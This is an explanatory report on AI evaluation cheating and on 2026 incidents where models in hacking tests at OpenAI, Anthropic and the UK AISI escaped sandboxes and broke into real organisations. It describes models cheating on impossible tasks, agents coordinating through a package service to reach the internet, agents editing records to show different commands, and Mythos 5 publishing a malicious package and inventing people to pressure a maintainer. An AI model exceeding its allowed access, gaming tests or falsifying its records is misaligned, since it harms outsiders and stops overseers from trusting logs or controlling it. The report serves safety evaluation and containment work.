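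An earlier experiment did find that more capable models generally cheated more often. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that models could succeed only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The results may be compatible. A more capable model is better at finding shortcuts, and an impossible task leaves it no honest alternative. On an ordinary task, it also has less need of a shortcut.

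AISI accidentally made one of its hacking tests impossible by misconfiguring it, and the model kept looking for a way to complete it. The model eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The model did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. AISI has since tightened its security.

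Asking the models about their conduct did not reliably reveal cheating. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thought might be a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning also had gaps. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and in 87% of its cheating cases it wrote none for the action that constituted cheating. The Decoder reports that in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning contained no sign that anything was unauthorised. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. METR's 2025 results were more encouraging. With OpenAI's help, METR ran an automatic classifier over the reasoning from 2,752 past queries to o3, and the flagged cases it reviewed contained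 explicit reasoning about cheating. Monitoring reasoning therefore seems to work for some models and tasks, but reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is only weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

### Checks and their costs

Testers rely most on transcript review, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also recommends for finding refusals and faulty tools. Its main drawback is the time it takes. METR runs each of its software tasks six times, for a total of more than 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but with repairs, restarts and several people checking every suspicious run, the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Outside testers have sometimes had a week or less with a model before its release.

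Automatic monitors reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving several language models a transcript, the intended solution and a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. Each model rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports a case if the average is at least 5. Including the intended solution improved the reviews a great deal, because hacking exercises hide their answers in so many ways that an honest solution can look suspicious.

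People still have to check the runs that a monitor flags, because false alarms outnumber real cases when cheating is rare. Suppose 0.3% of 10,000 runs contain cheating, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs. It will flag about 28 cheating runs and 499 honest ones, so only about one flag in 19 will be correct. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each flagged run, checking them all will take about 176 hours.

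It is harder to find out what a monitor has missed. METR compared two methods on runs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking unusually high scores revealed three cases of cheating and an automatic monitor found four, but two cases were the same, so METR knew of five. If the two methods miss cases independently, the best estimate of the total is six (3 × 4 / 2), not counting any kind of cheating that neither method can detect. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says it has since improved its monitors, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and others on how to build and validate such tools.

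Developers might want to use the same monitors in training to penalise cheating. METR warns that this could teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect, and prefers that developers repair the loophole. Testers can also repair the loophole and repeat the run, which gives them an honest attempt instead of a guess about q. But repairs take time, and a model given many tasks may find another loophole in each task.

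A solvability check can catch faults like the one in AISI's misconfigured test. Testers run a known solution, or have a person attempt the task, in the same set-up the model will use. A stored solution is quick to run, but a person may need days to complete a long task. The check shows that the task can be solved as intended, but it doesn't rule out unintended solutions. METR removed or changed some tasks in January 2026 because they were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to cheat on.

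Clearer rules help testers decide which runs to disqualify. On CVE-Bench, CAISI had told models not to look up further details of a flaw, although it considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. It had never said that models must use the specified flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new wording, which allows models to inspect source code, forbids looking up attack code and warns that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. The new rules also reduced false alarms from the automatic reviewers.

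Telling a model not to cheat does not necessarily stop it. METR added such instructions to one of o3's tasks, but they made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts under each instruction. Testers therefore also have to enforce the rules, for example by having a language model check each run and fail those that break them. Failing these runs brings back the problem of counting cheats as failures, so testers should report the number of disqualified runs beside the score.

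Restricting internet access is more effective against copied answers, but it can cause under-elicitation. Models also use the internet to install software and read documentation, and a real attacker would have internet access. CAISI decided to run coding tests entirely offline and to let models in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites.

Evaluators can also let outsiders look for problems. When users discovered a loophole in SWE-bench, they could work out how much it had affected the leaderboard because the records of runs were public. Publishing all the transcripts from a private test would spoil it, since they reveal the tasks and often the answers, so CAISI suggests releasing a representative sample.

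Some newer tests have no scoring program for a model to exploit. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none useful. Expert grading removes only some shortcuts, because a model can still persuade a grader with work that isn't good.

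## Tests that reached real systems, 2026

Models that take shortcuts in a test sometimes act outside it. In 2026, models taking hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked companies and people who had no part in the tests.

Strong elicitation contributed to these incidents. Testers who want to see everything a model can do switch off the filters that normally block hacking, so nothing stops an attack on the wrong system. They set an open-ended goal, which leaves the model to work out which systems it may attack, and allow a very large token budget, which gives it time to try unlikely routes. They also make the target look real, so it is hard to tell apart from a real company.

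### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first of these incidents to become public arose from training runs that OpenAI began in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had cut many of its agents off from the internet and from each other, but let them install software through a shared package service. OpenAI unintentionally gave one agent a task that required online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through the package service. A few days later, another agent with a similar problem used the service to leave a note asking for its missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and by the end of May some had reached the internet.

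OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to its technical report, an internal team saw in late May that agents were using the message board and the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the board, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy use crashed the package service on July 4, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service, which also erased the board, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders handling the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. Agents built a new board on July 8.

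In the ExploitGym test, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model of similar size, which caused most of the trouble. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Investigators found the connection on July 20, after an alert about OpenAI's internal network the day before, and OpenAI announced it on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that, a day before this announcement, OpenAI had described pausing a different pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

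OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's public paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each string, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

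The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the training runs in May and the investigated agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the researchers reported that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

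In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, a finding that affects every test that depends on reading transcripts. All the examples were small in scale. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different logs, but testers would be safer with a record of each action that the model cannot edit.

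Unsolved tasks were a large part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700)). Agents with larger reasoning budgets also joined the board more often. OpenAI had given some agents far more reasoning than its public products allow, to measure their maximum ability.

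### Anthropic's search of its own tests

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet led to break-ins at three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

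In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model, also unable to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

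Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

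Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. An alignment test that repeated the same conditions 1,000 times would miss behaviour that rare about 96% of the time ((1 − 1/23,500)^1,000). But most of the 141,006 runs may never have had a working connection, so the rate among connected runs could be far higher.

### The UK institute and later cases

The rate was much higher in AISI's tests. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges with open internet access and the developers' hacking filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

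In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the tests, although it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack independently. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

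Other developers confirmed cases of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. These cases still widen the problem, because any agent that has a browser and meets an obstacle could do something similar, even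 in a test unrelated to hacking.

### Three ways onto the internet

The agents reached the internet for a different reason at each of the three organisations:

| Tester | How agents got online | Main failure of design or supervision | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited unknown flaws in a package service | Staff resumed testing without understanding earlier warnings | An internal security alert, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in |
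| Anthropic and Irregular | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Nobody checked that the environment matched the prompt | A search of old transcripts |
| AISI | AISI gave them access so they could download tools | AISI did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved | A general security alert |

No single fix would have prevented all three incidents. Anthropic could have prevented its incident by checking the connection. OpenAI had intended to seal its sandbox, but the package service inside it could reach the internet, so the agents only had to take control of that service to get online. AISI's connection worked as planned, but there were no limits on what agents did with it.

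The incidents had more in common once the agents were online. In each set of tests, some agents had found the intended route blocked or believed it was. OpenAI's agents had tasks with no known solution, two of Anthropic's models could not reach their simulated targets, and a faulty prompt led some of AISI's agents to conclude they could succeed only by going outside the task. AISI does not think the prompt fully explains what happened, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

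The prompts also set too few limits. Anthropic's did not state which systems Claude could attack, and AISI's did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, but OpenAI's later experiments suggest they can make a large difference. In one test, a model compromised systems outside its task less than one-hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and scaffold from OpenAI's ordinary products. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI did not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the scaffold. But it suggests that testers could switch off the filters that hide a model's hacking ability while keeping instructions about where the model may use it.

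None of the three had live monitoring suited to the tests. OpenAI already ran automated monitors over its models' reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

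### How the models read the evidence

A capable hacker who accidentally left a training exercise would probably notice. Anthropic's models responded to the evidence in different ways.

Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

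The research model checked at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later reversed that conclusion and stopped the attack. In July, Anthropic cautiously took this as a sign that newer models might behave better. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that publishing its package there would be wrong. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners ran its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

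To test whether Mythos 5 could interpret this evidence correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly described new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet, so this does not prove that the reasoning was biased. Suppose the prompt leaves a model 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each output is four times as likely if the system is real as if it is simulated. The chance that the internet is real is still only about 4% after one such output, but about 91% after five independent ones. Mythos 5 could reasonably have dismissed the first few signs, but it took 1,881 actions and never checked systematically. A very realistic simulation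 would make each sign less informative, which is one reason Anthropic was more forgiving in its first report.

The results of a second experiment are harder to explain as an honest mistake by Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the evidence. It avoided its original route in every replay only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

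Reminders about the limits of the task worked best when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and in none without a reminder. One line at the start of a prompt may therefore have little effect hundreds of actions later.

The experiments have limits. They draw on a few unusual transcripts, other language models graded most of the results, and each replay began partway through a run that was already going wrong. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the individual percentages.

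### Anthropic's two diagnoses

On July 30, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told its models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic still thought Mythos 5 had gone too far in trying to get its package published.

By the end of August, Anthropic gave more weight to the models' conduct. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, after its replay experiments, Anthropic confirmed this view and admitted that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because its evidence was mainly what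 Claude had written.

Both diagnoses can be right, because they explain different things. Anthropic's break-ins could not have happened in a properly sealed environment, but the open connection does not explain why Mythos 5 carried on in replays where it acknowledged that the target might be real. AISI's tests strengthen the case for an alignment problem, since Mythos 5 attacked outsiders even though it had been deliberately given internet access. However, AISI could not establish to what extent the model thought the scenario was fictional. The problem also seems limited in scope, as Anthropic found no sign that its models in the four incidents had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

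Anthropic had no warning of any of this from its pre-release testing, which had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's limits. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The meaning of the lower rate is unclear. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation. Testing in a safe replica cannot easily settle this, since a model that recognises the replica may behave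 differently on a real network.

### Pauses and new rules

All three organisations stopped tests while they investigated. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic briefly stopped its internal hacking tests and stopped external tests of its unreleased models for longer. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

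When Anthropic resumed outside testing, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices:

- Run hacking tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the configuration before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox first, under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
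- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if it goes outside those limits.

Anthropic wants prompts to give the model instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than make claims about its environment. If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but a false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to treat a real company as a simulation.

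For its own tests, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks attempts to break out of a test environment before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. In retrospective tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another new monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that independently checks where network traffic goes would not have this weakness.

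OpenAI now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Some workloads may use a controlled internet cache, and OpenAI decides case by case whether other research can use it. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires automated monitoring of reasoning in training and evaluations that use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is a long time for agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of roughly 300 every half hour.

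According to its August technical report, OpenAI was also building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if staff did not respond to an alert within a short time. Automatic shutdown would not have ended the June 27 test, because staff responded to the alert and let the test continue.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI (2026) now holds that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its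 internal evaluations after the October cases, which is a stricter limit on access than AISI's.

Anthropic also commissioned METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of Anthropic's risk report was a separate project. AISI also planned a review by METR, but had not settled the review's scope when it published its own findings in August.

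### What tighter containment costs

Cutting off a model's internet access for safety can hide what it could do for a real attacker, as can the limits meant to stop models from copying answers. None of the three organisations has published a measurement of how much its new limits lower scores.

Testers could estimate how much removing internet access changes the results by running the same tasks with and without it, but this would be safest with an older or weaker model that has behaved well. The estimate might not apply to the newest models, which can do more with internet access and are also the most dangerous to connect.

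A local copy of the necessary software and documentation avoids some of the loss. It works best when the designers know beforehand what a solution requires, since on an open-ended range a model may need a tool that nobody thought to include. The supporting services also need protection, because OpenAI's package service was a safety measure of this kind.

The longer an attempt runs, the more likely a live monitor is to end it by mistake. If a monitor wrongly ends a run on one honest action in 10,000, it will stop about 17% of honest attempts that take 1,881 actions, as Mythos 5's did. At one in 1,000, it will stop about 85%. Long attempts best reveal what strong models can do, so even a small error rate could make a model look much weaker. Evaluators could have a person review the alert and resume the run if it was false, provided they can save the state of the test and have enough staff.

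Explicit limits on scope are a cue that the task is an exercise, which may change how the model behaves. They also rule out some methods that a real attacker would use, such as deceiving an employee. Testers can allow those methods in a simulation, for example by having another model play the employee, but the result then depends on whether the simulated employee is as cautious as a real one.

The incidents also revealed abilities that the tests had not measured. Many of OpenAI's agents were stuck on unsolved tasks, yet together the agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and broke into a company's production systems. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. ExploitGym was meant to test each agent separately, so its scores provide little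 evidence of what hundreds of cooperating agents could do for an attacker. Measuring that safely would require a sealed test range large enough for the whole group, with no shared service that connects to outside systems.
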